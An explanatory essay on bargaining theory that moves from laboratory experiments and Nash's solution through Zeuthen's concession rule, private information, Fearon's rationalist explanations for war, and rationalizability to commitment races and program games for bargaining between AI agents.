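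Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found in 1988 that many agreements in bargaining experiments came in the final seconds before the deadline. The timing of agreements depended much less on the details of the game than their terms did. Unlike in Rubinstein's game, players lost nothing by waiting as long as they agreed before time ran out, and a player who made the last offer left the other no time for a counteroffer. If both players wait that long, a slow reply can prevent an agreement. Civil court cases can follow a similar pattern. In one sample that Gerald Williams reported in 1983, 70 percent of cases settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13 percent on the day itself.

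Claims are harder to reconcile when each side sincerely believes its own. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which students played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit. Both sides read the same case file and predicted what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did and considered higher settlements fair.

In a version from 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer told some students their role before they read the file and others only afterwards. Twenty-eight percent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others. Both groups had the same facts and the same amounts at stake when they began to negotiate. The likely explanation is that people read the evidence selectively once they know which side they are on.

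Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides judged local salaries by comparing them with those in similar districts, but the unions tended to choose higher-paying districts than the boards did. These were experienced negotiators with a lot at stake, so the bias also occurs outside the laboratory.

### Teaching a group a convention

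The students in Roth's experiments brought their own ideas of fairness. Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tried to replace such ideas with new ones. Their subjects, 252 undergraduates at the University of Michigan, played the smoothed version of Nash's demand game for lottery tickets in groups of 12. They first played ten practice games against computer players, whose demands gradually approached one of four solutions, and then 40 games against each other, changing partners and roles. A screen showed the latest demands of everyone else in the group and, in most sessions, how many tickets a player could expect to win from any demand against them.

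| Solution the group practised | Tickets for the two players | What happened in the real games |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 4.1 and 4.1 | The group moved away |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.8 and 3.4 | The group stayed fairly close |
| Nash | 8.4 and 2.9 | The group stayed close |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 and 2.1 | The group moved away |

The training worked at first, and each group began its real games fairly close to the solution it had practised. Whether it stayed there depended on incentives. If players can make any demand, smoothing leaves only one equilibrium, close to the Nash solution. But these players could change their demands only in steps of a tenth of a ticket, which left 12 equilibria, ranging from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5). Of the four solutions, only the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions lie within this range. Groups that had practised a solution outside the range moved towards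 the range. The typical player responded to differences worth about a tenth of a penny. Groups without the display of expected winnings behaved much the same.

Precedent could therefore influence which equilibrium a group played, but it couldn't keep the group at an outcome where individuals gained by changing their demands. The same is true of which side of the road people drive on, Binmore and colleagues' standard example of a focal point. Driving on the left became customary in England, and on the right in France, before there were any laws about it, and in both countries each driver has an interest in doing what the others do.

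After the games, the experimenters asked the students what a fair division would be. The typical answer in each group was close to what that group had ended up doing. If one group's median final demand was a ticket higher than another's, the median demand it called fair was also about a ticket higher. Individual answers varied much more. The students' idea of fairness seems to have followed from the agreements they had been making, whereas the usual explanation is that people choose an agreement because they think it fair. Roth's results are compatible with this, since his players had no record of what others had agreed on and could use only the norms they already had.

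### Where a long history leads

In 1993 H. Peyton Young published a mathematical model of how bargaining conventions change over a very long time. The model has two large populations, such as landlords and tenants. In each round, a member of one population plays the Nash demand game with a member of the other. Neither knows the other's preferences. Each looks at a random sample of recent demands by the other population and usually makes the demand that would do best against that sample. Occasionally a player demands something else by mistake.

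Once a division has lasted long enough, every sample looks the same and people keep repeating it. Only a run of errors can upset such a convention. Suppose one population has the first agent's preferences from the division example, the other has the second agent's, and they have settled on an even split, with demands in whole dollars. By chance, several members of the first population ask for 51 dollars. A member of the second who sees these errors in their sample can keep asking for 50 and sometimes get nothing, or ask for 49 and be sure of getting it. Asking for 49 lowers their payoff by only about 1 percent, from √50 to √49, so it is better to give way once slightly more than 1 percent of the sample asks for 51. The same concession lowers the payoff of someone in the first population by 2 percent, so they give way only if at least 2 percent of their sample asks for too much. Errors are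 therefore more likely to move the convention in the first population's favour.

More generally, the population that would lose the smaller fraction of its payoff by giving up a dollar gives way more easily. That is the second population when the first gets less than 66.67 dollars, and the first when it gets more, so errors tend to push the division towards the Nash solution. The same comparison of proportional losses led to the Nash solution in Nash's smoothed game, although the risk there came from uncertainty about the sum rather than other people's errors. Young proved that if errors are rare and samples are large, the populations spend almost all their time at or near the Nash solution, wherever they started.

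The result is impressive because nobody in the model knows the other side's utility, let alone accepts Nash's axioms, but it does require a kind of symmetry. If members of the first population see twice as many past demands as members of the second, it takes twice as many errors to change what they demand, and the long-run division gives them 80 dollars. Young also showed that an even split is the stable division if people sometimes change sides, so that both roles contain the same kinds of people.

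The pull towards the Nash solution can also be very weak. If each person samples 100 past demands, two errors are enough to upset either an even split or a division into 90 and 10 dollars. With samples of 1,000, all the conventions that give the first population from 65 to 71 dollars tie as the hardest to upset. If errors are rare, it could take longer than any society lasts for enough of them to coincide, and until then people may keep whatever division they happened to start with.

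Young's theorem describes where a long series of bargains leads, so it doesn't show what two people should do in the first one. Two firms negotiating a kind of contract that nobody has signed before have no past demands to sample, and whether they could work out what to expect from each other by reasoning alone is a separate question. Bargainers who have precedents still need to agree on which ones are relevant. In Young's model, everyone draws on the same record and there is no doubt about which past bargains count. But the unions and school boards in Pennsylvania had many earlier salary agreements, and each side chose the ones that suited it.

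## Does the Nash solution explain how conflict is avoided?

The Nash solution doesn't explain how bargainers avoid conflict, because its axioms exclude outcomes such as strikes and wars from the start. An older theory of concessions offers an explanation and leads to the same agreement, but it relies on a strange assumption about what bargainers expect from each other. Nash's theory also assumes that bargainers know each other's preferences and can make binding agreements. Without these assumptions, rational bargainers may end up in conflict.

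### How the axioms exclude conflict

In Nash's model, conflict appears only as the disagreement point. Kıbrıs points out that either agent can cause disagreement alone, while any other outcome needs the consent of both. The disagreement point affects the solution, but the efficiency axiom ensures that the agents never end up there. Nash's argument for this is that if two rational people each expect a certain gain, some agreement must provide those gains, and he assumes that they "would simply agree" to it.

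Of Nash's axioms, only efficiency excludes conflict. A rule that always selects disagreement satisfies all the others, because it treats the agents symmetrically, doesn't depend on the units of their payoffs, and doesn't change when other options are removed. Roth's version of the theorem doesn't assume efficiency, but it requires both agents to do better than at disagreement, which excludes conflict even more directly.

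### Zeuthen's concession rule

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen tried to explain in 1930 why one side in a wage dispute gives way. Suppose each agent has made a proposal and believes that if it insists, the other will either accept or break off the talks. Accepting the other's proposal is safe, while insisting is a gamble. If disagreement pays nothing, the highest chance of breakdown that an agent would accept is

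(payoff from its own proposal − payoff from the other's proposal) / payoff from its own proposal.

Zeuthen's rule is that the agent with the lower limit makes the next concession, because it is less willing to risk conflict.

In the division example, suppose the first agent asks for 80 dollars and the second offers it 50. The first agent's limit is (80 − 50)/80 = 0.375. The second agent would keep 50 dollars under its own proposal and 20 under the first agent's, so its payoffs are 7.07 and 4.47. Its limit is (7.07 − 4.47)/7.07 = 0.368, which is lower, so the second agent concedes.

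Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, credits Harsanyi with restating this theory in terms of modern utility and showing that it leads to the Nash solution. Harsanyi did so in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956). In the example, the second agent's limit is lower because 4.47/7.07 is greater than 50/80, so 80 × 4.47 is greater than 50 × 7.07. The product of the two agents' payoffs is therefore 358 under the first agent's proposal and 354 under the second's. So the agent whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes.

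To make the first agent concede next, the second agent needs a proposal with a product above 358. The smallest whole-dollar concession that does this is an offer of 52 dollars, which raises the product to 360. The first agent now has the lower limit, so it reduces its demand to 79 dollars, with a product of 362. If both continue to concede as little as they can, they meet at 67 dollars, the whole-dollar division closest to the Nash solution.

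This process avoids conflict only if both sides follow the rule. If the first agent stays at 80 after the second has offered 52, the rule gives the second no reason to concede again, and the talks stall. If the second agent thought the first would never concede, it would do better to accept the 20 dollars. Both agents therefore have a reason to appear stubborn.

Even if both are sincere, it isn't obvious why the agent with the lower limit should concede. The limit is the highest risk it would accept, not the risk it faces. If the second agent thinks there is only a 10 percent chance of breakdown, it should insist, whatever the first agent's limit is. *Two‑party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations* (Dias and Vetschera, 2022) cites Harsanyi's later defence of Zeuthen's rule as the only one consistent with the beliefs rational players can hold about each other. But this defence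 assumes that rationality determines what each side should expect.

Zeuthen's formula also allows the other side only two responses, to accept the whole proposal or to quit. Even after many rounds of small concessions, neither agent expects another. Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, objects that such bargainers "almost perversely ignore" the offers they have already seen. Saraydar's own model of this type confines the wage to a range.

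Dias and Vetschera try to make the theory more realistic by letting the risk of breakdown rise while neither side concedes. Each agent then needs to know only its own limit, and the one with the lower limit concedes first. In the example above, the second agent concedes when it thinks the talks have a 36.8 percent chance of failing. Dias and Vetschera expect breakdowns to be rare because concessions reduce the risk again. But if agents concede only when the risk is that large, some talks will probably fail before anyone concedes.

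Their model also lets bargainers expect to settle somewhere between the two proposals. Suppose the first agent expects to get all it asks for if the talks continue, while the second expects a payoff halfway between what the two proposals would give it. The second agent's expected payoff is then 5.77, and its limit falls to 0.225. If they keep forming expectations this way, the second agent makes every concession and the first gets its 80 dollars. In general, when both agents are averse or indifferent to risk, the process leads to a weighted Nash solution that favours the more confident agent. The division therefore depends on the agents' confidence, which isn't part of the bargaining problem as Nash described it.

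### Threats that nobody carries out

In his first paper, Nash assumed that neither agent could affect the other without the other's consent, so threats were impossible. He dropped this assumption in 1953. In his new game, each agent first commits to a threat that it will carry out if the talks fail. The agents then bargain, with the payoffs from these threats as the disagreement point.

Suppose two agents can share 10 units of freely transferable payoff. If they get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. Now suppose the first agent can reduce the second's payoff by 6 units by giving up 2 of its own, and commits itself to doing so if they fail to agree. Disagreement then leaves them with −2 and −6, which is 18 units less than they would share by agreeing. The Nash solution splits those 18 units equally, so the first agent ends up with −2 + 9 = 7 and the second with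 −6 + 9 = 3. The threat gains the first agent 2 units, even though it is never carried out.

If the disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, the first agent's share is (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2. A threat therefore increases an agent's share whenever carrying it out would hurt the other agent more than the one making it. Suppose the second agent can also make a threat, which would reduce the first agent's payoff by 3 units and its own by 1.

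| | Second agent makes no threat | Second agent threatens |
|---|---|---|
| First agent makes no threat | 5 and 5 | 4 and 6 |
| First agent threatens | 7 and 3 | 6 and 4 |

Each agent does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so both threaten and end up with 6 and 4. Since the shares always add up to 10, one agent's gain from a threat is the other's loss. Von Neumann had already shown that games of this kind have a definite value for each player. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar on Nash's Nobel Prize, Harsanyi notes that optimal threats in Nash's game have a similar property, in that each agent can secure its value by choosing the right threat, whatever the other threatens.

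The outcome is peaceful, but agents gain from having the power to do harm, so they have a reason to acquire it. If preparing each threat in the table uses up half a unit, both agents still prepare one, and together they lose 1 of the 10 units before the talks begin. The agreement is efficient in Nash's theory because the theory covers only what happens after the agents have prepared.

Threats also increase the loss if talks fail. When only the first agent can threaten, its threat raises the total loss from 10 units to 18. If some accident might end the talks, and the threat doesn't affect the chance of this, the first agent still gains by threatening as long as that chance is below one half. So even a considerable risk of conflict wouldn't deter it from threatening.

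Like Ana's threat to destroy some of Ben's money, these threats work only if the agents can't back down. Harsanyi explains that cooperative games, in Nash's sense, let players make both enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. But if agents can bind themselves, the second agent might commit to paying nothing, and the two commitments could clash even though both agents know all the facts. Another possible defence is a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it really cares about.

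### When bargainers don't know each other's values

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, dropped Nash's assumption that bargainers know each other's preferences, and studied a seller with one object and a single buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. Both are indifferent to risk. The theorem has four further conditions:

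1. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within its own range.
2. The two ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether the buyer values the object more than the seller does.
3. Neither side has to take part if they expect to lose by it.
4. No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

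Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to show that the theorem covers every possible procedure, including long exchanges of offers. For any equilibrium of any procedure, a mediator could privately ask both sides for their values, work out what they would have done in the procedure, and impose the result. If one side could gain by lying to the mediator, it could also have gained in the original procedure by acting as if it had a different value, so the original behaviour wasn't an equilibrium. So they only need to show that no mediator can both get honest answers and always bring about the efficient trade.

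Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 dollars. If the two sides traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, their average total gain would be 16.67 dollars, counting cases without a trade as zero. A seller with value v would trade with probability (100 − v)/100. A seller with a slightly lower value could pretend that their value was v, and would gain the difference each time they traded. To keep such sellers honest, the mediator has to let them expect at least that much more. Adding up these differences from 100 down to v, a seller with value v must expect a gain of at least

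(100 − v)²/200.

A seller with a value of 40 dollars, for example, must expect a gain of at least 18 dollars. This minimum averages 16.67 dollars over all sellers and, by the same reasoning, 16.67 over all buyers. The mediator would therefore need 33.33 dollars on average, but the trades create only 16.67, so an outsider would have to supply the other 16.67.

Without a subsidy, even the best procedures for buyers and sellers miss some worthwhile trades. One of the best is a game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two thirds of what the item is worth to them, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two thirds of what it is worth to them. If the item is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for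 $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they don't trade and lose a possible gain of $20.

In this equilibrium they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 dollars higher than the seller's. Schottmüller's *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (2023) puts the average gain at 9/64 of the top value, or 14.06 dollars here. This is about 84 percent of the possible gains. The same game has other equilibria, and in some of them the traders gain much less.

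Schottmüller also finds that bargainers can do better if they know less about their own values. Suppose buyers learn only whether their value is above 33.33 dollars, and sellers only whether theirs is below 66.67. They trade at 50 dollars if both conditions hold. This captures 88.9 percent of the possible gains, and finer categories can raise the figure to 97.5 percent. Some sellers will unknowingly sell for less than the object is worth to them, so this isn't much help to people who already know their values.

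The theorem doesn't apply to every negotiation with private information. If the seller's value is below 40 dollars and the buyer's is above 60, a fixed price of 50 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give an example with overlapping ranges, in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 captures all the gains, because trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. In the division example, both agents gain from any split that gives each something, so they could avoid conflict by dividing the money equally even if their attitudes to risk were private. The theorem matters most when it isn't clear whether there is anything to gain, as in many sales and mergers. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) studies the same problem for negotiations over several assets at once.

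### Why states fight

Private information can also cause conflict when both sides know that an agreement would benefit them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational governments would fight wars, which are costly. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is then worth 48 to the first state and 32 to the second. Both would prefer any settlement that gives the first state between 48 and 68, and the Nash solution gives it 58. Fearon shows that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, so an explanation of war has to show why governments fail to reach them.

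One of Fearon's explanations is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Suppose the first state's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and only the first state knows which. War is worth 32 to the first state if it is weak and 64 if it is strong. If the second state offers 64, it avoids war and keeps 36. If it offers 32, a weak opponent accepts and leaves it with 68, but a strong one fights and leaves it with an average of 16. The smaller offer gives the second state 42 on average, so it makes that offer despite an even chance of war. The first state can't solve the problem by reporting its strength, because a weak state would also claim to be strong.

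The second state makes the same offer whether or not war follows. *War Is in the Error Term* concludes more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular dispute led to war is as hard as explaining why a coin landed heads.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that private information explains some wars poorly. In the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of Hitler's aims. If the problem had been uncertainty about how much he wanted, better information should have led to a settlement. Long civil wars are also hard to explain this way, since both sides learn a great deal about each other in the first few years. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

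Fearon's other main explanation is that states may be unable to commit to a settlement. Suppose the territory yields 100 a year for three years, and a war would destroy a fifth of the remaining yield. The second state would win a war now with probability 0.7, but the first is growing stronger, and from next year the second state's chance will be only 0.1. The second state can expect 168 from fighting now. If it waits, the first state can expect 144 of the remaining 200 by fighting next year, so it will demand at least that much. Even if the second state gets all 100 this year, it can't expect more than 156 in total, so it attacks.

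Both states would prefer a settlement that gave the second state 60 a year and the first 40. This would be worth 180 to the second state and 120 to the first, which can expect only 72 from a war now. But the first state can't commit to not asking for more next year. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power also explain pre-emptive attacks and wars over territory that would make its owner stronger. He adds that a state may fight to avoid the cost of deterring an opponent indefinitely.

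Powell also discusses Fearon's explanation that some disputed objects are indivisible. If the two states can't divide the territory, they could still draw lots for it, which in the original example would give the first state a 58 percent chance of winning it. Both would prefer this to war, but the loser might refuse to hand the territory over. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as another commitment problem.

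Nash's assumptions set aside all three explanations. He assumed full knowledge of preferences, lotteries over indivisible goods, and parties who would keep any feasible agreement. A defender of Nash could reply that an agreement is feasible only if the parties would have reason to keep it. But when the first state is growing stronger, no such agreement gives the second state as much as it expects from war. Nash's theory covers only cases in which both sides can gain by agreeing, so on that definition it would not apply to this dispute.

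## Can rational bargainers who know the relevant facts still fail to agree?

Bargainers who know each other's values and can make binding commitments may still end up in conflict, because neither knows what the other will demand. Some game theorists have argued that one rational agent can work out what another will do. If so, rationality alone would make every bargaining problem determinate. Their opponents think that more than one choice is usually rational, so two agents can both choose rationally and still end up in conflict.

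### The search for one rational answer

Suppose a theory of rationality prescribed a strategy for every player in every game, and all the players knew the theory. They could then predict each other, so the prescribed strategies would have to form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, some player who believed the theory would gain by ignoring it. But most bargaining games have many equilibria, so the theory would also need a rule for selecting one. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to provide such a rule for every finite game in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988).

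Their theory prefers any equilibrium that is better for every player. Where the players' interests conflict, it uses risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that players need less confidence in each other to choose. Suppose the agents in the division example each name a division and get nothing unless they name the same one. Each is unsure whether the other will name an even split or 67 dollars for the first agent and 33 for the second. The first agent does better to name the 67–33 division if it thinks the probability that the other will do so is at least 50/(50 + 67), or 42.7 percent. For the second agent, whose utilities are 7.07 for 50 dollars and 5.74 for 33, the threshold is 7.07/(7.07 + 5.74), or 55.2 percent. These thresholds add up to 97.9 percent, compared with 102.1 percent for the even split, so the 67–33 division risk-dominates the even split.

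The division with the larger product of payoffs always wins such a comparison, so Harsanyi and Selten arrive at the Nash solution, this time from an argument about what players should expect.

Their theory doesn't always lead to agreement, though. In the scheduling game with only slots 1 and 2, the products are equal, and the theory can't favour an agent or a slot because of its name, so it has to treat the agents alike. In the only equilibrium that does, each agent names its favourite slot with a probability of three quarters. The theory therefore gives a determinate answer, but the agents meet only 37.5 percent of the time, and each expects a payoff of 0.75. Either would get 1 by giving way if the other knew it would.

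Harsanyi also changed his mind about the theory. Suppose two players each choose A or B. Each gets 9 if both choose A and 7 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 8 and the other gets nothing. The 1988 theory selects A, which is better for both. In 1995 Harsanyi proposed a new theory based on risk dominance alone. It favours B, because a player loses 7 by wrongly expecting the other to choose A, but only 1 by wrongly expecting B. Neither theory contains a logical mistake. Since a founder of the 1988 theory could hold both views, it is hard to believe that every rational player must arrive at the same one.

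### When several choices are rational

In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately worked out what follows if players know only the game and that everyone is rational. Their method deletes every strategy that isn't a best reply to any belief about the other player. It then repeats the deletion, allowing only beliefs about the strategies that remain, until there is nothing more to delete. The surviving strategies are called rationalizable.

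Sometimes only one choice is rational. Suppose that in the scheduling game the first person could run an errand worth 2 in slot 1 if the second person didn't turn up. Slot 1 would then be worth at least 2 to the first person, and any other slot at most 1, so a rational first person would name slot 1. The second person could work this out and would name slot 1 too.

In the original scheduling game, all three slots are rationalizable for both agents. The first can name slot 1 because it expects the second to name slot 1, and it can explain that expectation by supposing that the second expects it to name slot 1. The second can name slot 2 by the same reasoning about slot 2. Each agent knows the payoffs and knows that the other is rational, but they name different slots and don't meet. In the Nash demand game, every demand up to 100 dollars is also rationalizable.

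Pearce's paper also explains the flaw in the idea that players can deduce each other's choices. Anthony DiGiovanni quotes the passage in *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), a post about bargaining between AI systems. Pearce grants that a player could work out another's choice by imagining himself in the other's position, but only if just one choice is rational. He objects that this uniqueness is "not derived from fundamental rationality postulates, but is simply assumed". Nash made the same assumption when he started from the view that bargaining games have values.

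Pearce was particularly interested in situations without precedents, such as a nuclear war between superpowers, where players have no custom on which to base their expectations. Knowing each other's expectations would help. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger proved in 1995 that if two rational players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's expectations, those expectations form a Nash equilibrium. In the scheduling game, an agent that knew the other expected it to give way would also know that the other would hold out. But players who know each other's preferences may not know each other's expectations. Cristina Bicchieri, whom DiGiovanni also quotes, argued in the same year that it is implausible to assume that players' beliefs about each other's strategies are common knowledge.

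The philosopher Robert Stalnaker concluded in 1996 that decisions involving other agents don't need a special concept of rationality. He treated what others do like the weather, as "facts about an uncertain world" that an agent has more or less confident beliefs about. Knowing that the others are rational and what they want helps the agent predict their actions, but may not be enough. On this view, choosing an equilibrium means predicting what others will do, and a rational agent can predict wrongly.

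A follower of Harsanyi and Selten could reply that players might all learn the same theory. They could then predict each other, but they could do so just as well if they had all learned a rule that favours the taller player. The theory would be serving as a convention, and someone who had never heard of it wouldn't be irrational.

### How commitment turns doubt into conflict

If the two assistants could try again after naming different slots, a wrong forecast would do little harm, but commitments make it serious. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat. For example, someone buying a house could bet a third party $5,000 that they won't pay more than $16,000 for it. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell at that price than not at all, the buyer gets the house for $16,000. But the seller can make a similar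 bet about a higher price, and if both have done so, there may be no sale.

Vincent Crawford turned this idea into a formal model in 1982. In his model, both bargainers can try to commit themselves before they know how much they would lose by backing down. If both later find that they would lose too much, they fail to agree.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen showed in 2008 that small changes to this model give bargainers a very strong incentive to risk conflict. Suppose two risk-neutral agents would split 100 dollars evenly if neither were committed. Each can pay 1 dollar to attempt a commitment, and each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success. If only one succeeds, that agent gets what it demanded and the other gets the rest. If both succeed and the demands conflict, both get nothing. The table shows the average payoffs when each agent either waits or tries to commit to taking everything.

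| | Second agent waits | Second agent tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| First agent waits | 50 and 50 | 10 and 89 |
| First agent tries to commit | 89 and 10 | 17 and 17 |

Each agent does better by trying to commit, whatever the other does, so both try. They end in conflict 64 percent of the time.

Smaller demands don't change this. Committing to 50 dollars or less is worse than waiting, because it costs a dollar and never brings in more. Any two demands above 50 dollars conflict, so an agent that commits may as well demand everything. That leaves each agent with only one rationalizable strategy. Each correctly predicts what the other will do and is uncertain only about whether the commitment attempts will succeed.

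The result depends on this uncertainty. If commitments always succeeded, an agent facing a committed opponent would rather wait and save its dollar. Either agent could then be the one that commits, so there would again be several equilibria.

Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul (2000) also obtained a determinate outcome in which delay wastes part of the gains. In their model, there is a small chance that each bargainer is obstinate, always demanding the same share and never accepting less. Rational bargainers can gain by pretending to be obstinate. Suppose both sides demand 60 of the 100 dollars, each has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, and money loses about 1 percent of its value per day of delay. Giving in now brings 40 dollars. Waiting another day costs about 40 cents but brings an extra 20 dollars if the other side gives in. A rational bargainer is indifferent between the two if the other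 side has about a 2 percent chance of giving in each day, and in equilibrium both sides give in at that rate.

The longer one side holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate, and after about 230 days only obstinate bargainers are left. Most pairs settle much earlier, after 25 days on average. But a rational bargainer is always indifferent between waiting and taking 40 dollars at once, so each can expect only the equivalent of 40 dollars. Delay therefore uses up about a fifth of the money.

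This is the only equilibrium once both sides have made their demands, and it doesn't depend on the order of offers as long as both sides can make them frequently. In Abreu and Gul's full model, bargainers can choose which of many obstinate demands to imitate, and the delay disappears as obstinate bargainers become extremely rare. The model still relies on a kind of private information, because neither side knows whether the other is obstinate.

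In these models, both sides choose their commitments at the same time. If one side can commit first and the other sees the commitment, the first has an advantage, so both have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Agents may bind themselves before they have thought carefully, and some of their commitments may be incompatible.

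Agents can fail to agree even when neither needs to rush to commit. A common argument is that a sophisticated agent has no need to rush because it can be "updateless", which means that it acts on whatever policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what the others were doing. DiGiovanni's earlier post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* accepts that this could prevent foolish commitments, such as one made by an agent that had overlooked a fair compromise. But if both agents ignore what they know about each other's demands, they are in effect choosing at the same moment. Each will hold out if it is confident enough that the other will give way, and since their starting beliefs may differ, both may hold out.

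### Programs that can read each other

Ellingsen and Miettinen's agents would both prefer the top left corner of their table, where each gets 50 dollars, but neither can promise to wait if the other does. A program game makes such promises possible. In the version that DiGiovanni and colleagues use, two players simultaneously submit computer programs, p₁ and p₂. Each program reads the other and then chooses an action, so the actions are p₁(p₂) and p₂(p₁).

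A 1984 program by Preston McAfee shows how this helps. It cooperates exactly when the other program's code is identical to its own. In the table above, cooperating would mean waiting. If both players submit this program, both wait, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then try to commit. This works because both players want to move to the same outcome. DiGiovanni's earlier post distinguishes such collective action problems from bargaining problems, where there is no single outcome that both programs can be written to reach.

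Letting players bargain through programs tends to add equilibria. Moshe Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that a program game has an equilibrium for every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. The players therefore still have to choose among programs, as they had to choose among demands.

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't assume that the players manage this. They use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium, which consists of a program and a belief for each player. The belief assigns probabilities to the programs the other player might submit, and each player's program must be the best choice given that belief. The beliefs can be wrong. Players don't even have to believe that the other player is rational, so the concept allows more outcomes than rationalizability does.

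In the scheduling game, the second agent could submit a program that names slot 1 if the first agent's program is "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. This looks sensible, because it gets the second agent's favourite slot from an opponent that would accept it and avoids a clash with one that will never move. The first agent may therefore expect to face this program, and the best reply to it is "always slot 1". If the second agent reasons the same way, it submits "always slot 2". The programs read each other perfectly, but neither is written to respond to what it reads, so the two people don't meet.

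The first agent doesn't need to be very confident to do this. Suppose it thinks that the second will submit either the yielding program, with probability p, or "always slot 2". It can get a certain 1 by submitting "always slot 2". With "always slot 1", it expects 3p, which is more than 1 if p is above one third. If both agents submitted yielding programs, they would clash, because each program names its own agent's favourite slot when the other isn't an "always" program.

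A program game has only one moment of choice, but DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes a longer process. In the first stage, two agents, Alice and Bob, can partly bind themselves, for instance by ruling out any share below half. They can also open or close channels through which they learn about each other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new ways to commit. Once each knows which program the other has settled on, the programs make demands. If the demands are compatible, Alice and Bob divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise each carries out its plan for failed talks, such as walking away or fighting.

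The model leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is credible, so neither private information nor a lack of credibility can explain a conflict in it. It also doesn't assume that the agents predict each other correctly or play an equilibrium.

### Three ways to avoid a clash

*Taboo “equilibrium”* asks why agents with such powers wouldn't always make compatible demands. It considers three ways they might try to do so and explains how each could fail.

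Bob could look at Alice's program before he chooses his own, perhaps on a server they both trust, and then make a demand that fits hers. But if he looks, he is probably willing to adapt, so Alice has a reason to write a program that demands more if he has looked. The revised text of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* notes that a program might take into account whether the other agent checked it before committing. Even if Alice can't write such a program, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Bob looks.

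Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 dollars, both value money at face value, and they get nothing if their demands conflict. Bob expects Alice to demand 80 dollars if he looks, so looking would get him 20 for certain. Demanding 50 without looking gets him 50 if her demand is compatible with his. He does better not to look if he thinks the chance of compatible demands is above 40 percent, so he may accept a risk of conflict of almost 60 percent. If he has the second agent's square-root payoffs from the division example, that chance must be above 63 percent.

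Both could gain if Alice promised not to punish Bob for looking. Then, if she planned to demand 50, Bob would look and accept the other 50. But he would have to check her promise before relying on it, and checking it might itself count as looking. She could try to publish the promise without revealing her demand, but he might worry about being punished for reading the promise too. Schelling had already noticed that people sometimes do better if messages can't reach them, since a threat has no effect on someone who hasn't heard it. DiGiovanni adds that this is a problem for the usual prediction that agents will play a Nash equilibrium. For that prediction to be reasonable, an agent might have to learn so much about its opponent that it would end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it.

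Bob could also choose without looking, but submit a program that lowers its demand if it would otherwise clash with Alice's. Her program can read this instruction, so she again has an incentive to demand more. Suppose Bob's program starts at 50 dollars and drops to 20 if there is a clash. If Alice's program would otherwise have asked for 50, it can now ask for 80 and get it. Bob's concession rewards her for causing the clash. A program that never goes below 50 might lead to conflict, but it doesn't encourage her to ask for more. Programs that renegotiate are different because they respond only if the other side hasn't raised its demand to exploit them.

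The third way relies on Alice and Bob thinking alike. If each believes they both use the same decision procedure, each may treat their own choice as settling the other's, even if they can't communicate. Bob might then demand 50 dollars because he thinks Alice will demand 50 if and only if he does. Some decision theories, called acausal, endorse this kind of reasoning.

Inferring the other bargainer's choice from one's own is most convincing for exact copies with the same evidence. Agents that merely accept the same decision theory could still model the situation differently, notice different facts about each other, or take different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. They then share the theory as an ideal but use different procedures to choose. If Bob knows this, his own fair demand is much weaker evidence of what Alice will do.

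Even exact copies can have trouble agreeing. In the scheduling game, if both agents name their own favourite slot, or both name the other's, they clash. They have to settle for slot 3 or rely on something outside the payoffs, such as a coin toss that both can see.

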